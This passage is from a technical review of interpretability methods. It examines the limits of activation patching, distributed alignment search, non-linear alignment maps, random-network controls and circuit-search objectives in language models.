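Two real signals can cancel within a state. Let w = (1, −1) and Δ = (1, 1), and suppose the network computes and uses both coordinates. The first has an effect of 1, the second has an effect of −1, and the whole state has no effect. The best direction is the first coordinate, so the search has found a genuine feature, although it would get no credit under step 3.

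The same numbers also fit a hidden pathway. If we take (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 as the axes, the states differ only along the first and the output depends only on the second. Whole-state patching therefore cannot settle whether a layer contains a dormant direction or two cancelling signals, the question on which Makelov and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues. Prompts that change only one of the supposed signals could help, as the pairs that changed only the noun's number did at the readout.

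Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect, and that the median net effect at the 4,300 sites was at most about 0.001T. This establishes what a site contributes on the tested prompts, but the network may still compute two opposing signals there that would not cancel on other prompts.

A site may also affect the output only when other sites are patched with it. If a later component responds only when three tokens all carry their source values, patching any one or two of them has no effect. G* patches only one other region along with the site, so it would miss this case. It also misses information carried by the earlier tokens of a region, because it patches only the last token. And later components may compensate for a whole-state patch, as the backup heads do in the name task, which would make an important site appear to have little effect.

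The reference can also be too high. In Pythia-410M, copying the whole states at the adjective and verb of a film review had up to 121.7% of the effect of replacing the entire input. The mixture of base and source states moved the answer further than the source prompt does.

Patching a subspace should sometimes work better than patching the whole state. RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities, includes tests in which a patch should change one attribute of a city, such as its country, and leave the others unchanged. Whole-state patching fails these tests because it transfers all the attributes. A subspace that passes them isolates one attribute from the others, so its higher accuracy is not a sign of overshoot.

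### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS rotates a state before swapping some of its coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replace the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function φ. The patch computes φ for both states, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, and applies the inverse of φ to return to an ordinary state. They prove that if φ is unrestricted, then for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ gives perfect interchange accuracy.

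The proof assumes that the network solves the task and makes four other assumptions. The possible inputs are countable, as text prompts are. Different inputs always produce different states at every layer. Every possible answer results from some state at each layer. And the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

If every input leaves a distinct state, a complicated enough φ can identify the input from that state and compute the algorithm's variables. If the network can also give every answer, φ's inverse can turn any combination of variables into a state that produces the required answer. The network itself doesn't have to compute the variables.

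The theorem doesn't establish whether training would find such a function or whether it would work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as φ and tested them on held-out data. The task was to compare two pairs of objects. With rotations, it was hard to find the two equality variables in the third layer of a small network, as in the original DAS experiments, but with non-linear maps the researchers found them almost perfectly in every layer. A claim about where a network computes something can therefore depend on which maps the experimenter allows.

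In networks with random weights, the most complex maps still exceeded 80% on this task. On the name task, non-linear maps reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia-410M begins to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Rotations approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's.

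In practice, even the non-linear maps stayed at around 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small. Restricting φ to rotations avoids the extreme result, but it assumes that the network stores its variables along linear directions, and there is evidence that some concepts are not stored that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, which is the dilemma in their title.

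Restricted searches can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in arithmetic on four-digit numbers. Interchange accuracy on held-out problems was 1.6% in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. But a learned rotation can also outdo the whole state, even when the search is restricted to a single direction, as it was when Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the excess.

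### Random networks and rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It argues that experimenters should run the same analysis on a comparable network without the supposed mechanism, such as one with random weights, and report how much more they find in the trained one. Retraining or reinitialising only some layers would make the comparison more specific. This control would have exposed the problem on Sutter and colleagues' name task, because the random models scored 100%.

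Testing a method on a random network shows whether the method needs a trained network to succeed. Unlike whole-state patching, it doesn't show whether the trained network uses a particular site. CausalGym had already found that DAS has some effect at every token even in a newly initialised model. Subtracting that baseline would still leave any excess that grows with training, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found no reason to expect the excess to shrink as models improve. The largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to T, grew by 24% to 41% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes in a model family.

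*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes a method that is too flexible from a network that really contains several sufficient pathways. Limiting the method helps with the first problem, but the second calls for more specific interventions. Even a very small network can have more than one candidate pathway. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained recurrent networks with six hidden units to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. It calculated the exact success rate of patching different sets of units over all 512 combinations of base prefix, source prefix and continuation. In two of the 13 networks it examined along one path between training checkpoints, more than one set passed the same threshold. The calculation covered every combination, so more sampling could not have reduced the number of candidates.

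Circuit searches have a related problem with their objective. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the usual score for a circuit, which measures how little the model's output probabilities change when activations from other prompts replace everything outside the circuit. They compared circuits of equal size from four automatic search methods on four tasks in pretrained models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better score gave the intact model's answer less often on new prompts.

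They attribute this partly to the replaced signals, which put the remaining components in conditions that do not occur in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the preference in 96 of 100 cases, though they had selected these cases from the most persistent ones. Among circuits they made by editing a published circuit for comparing years, the share of wrong preferences was 4.4% when they replaced signals with activations from other prompts and 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros.

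Some disagreement is inevitable because one measure compares probabilities and the other counts answers. Geng and colleagues also replace everything outside the circuit when they count answers, so the circuit they rate better is the one that reproduces more answers under that replacement. The intact model may use a different circuit.
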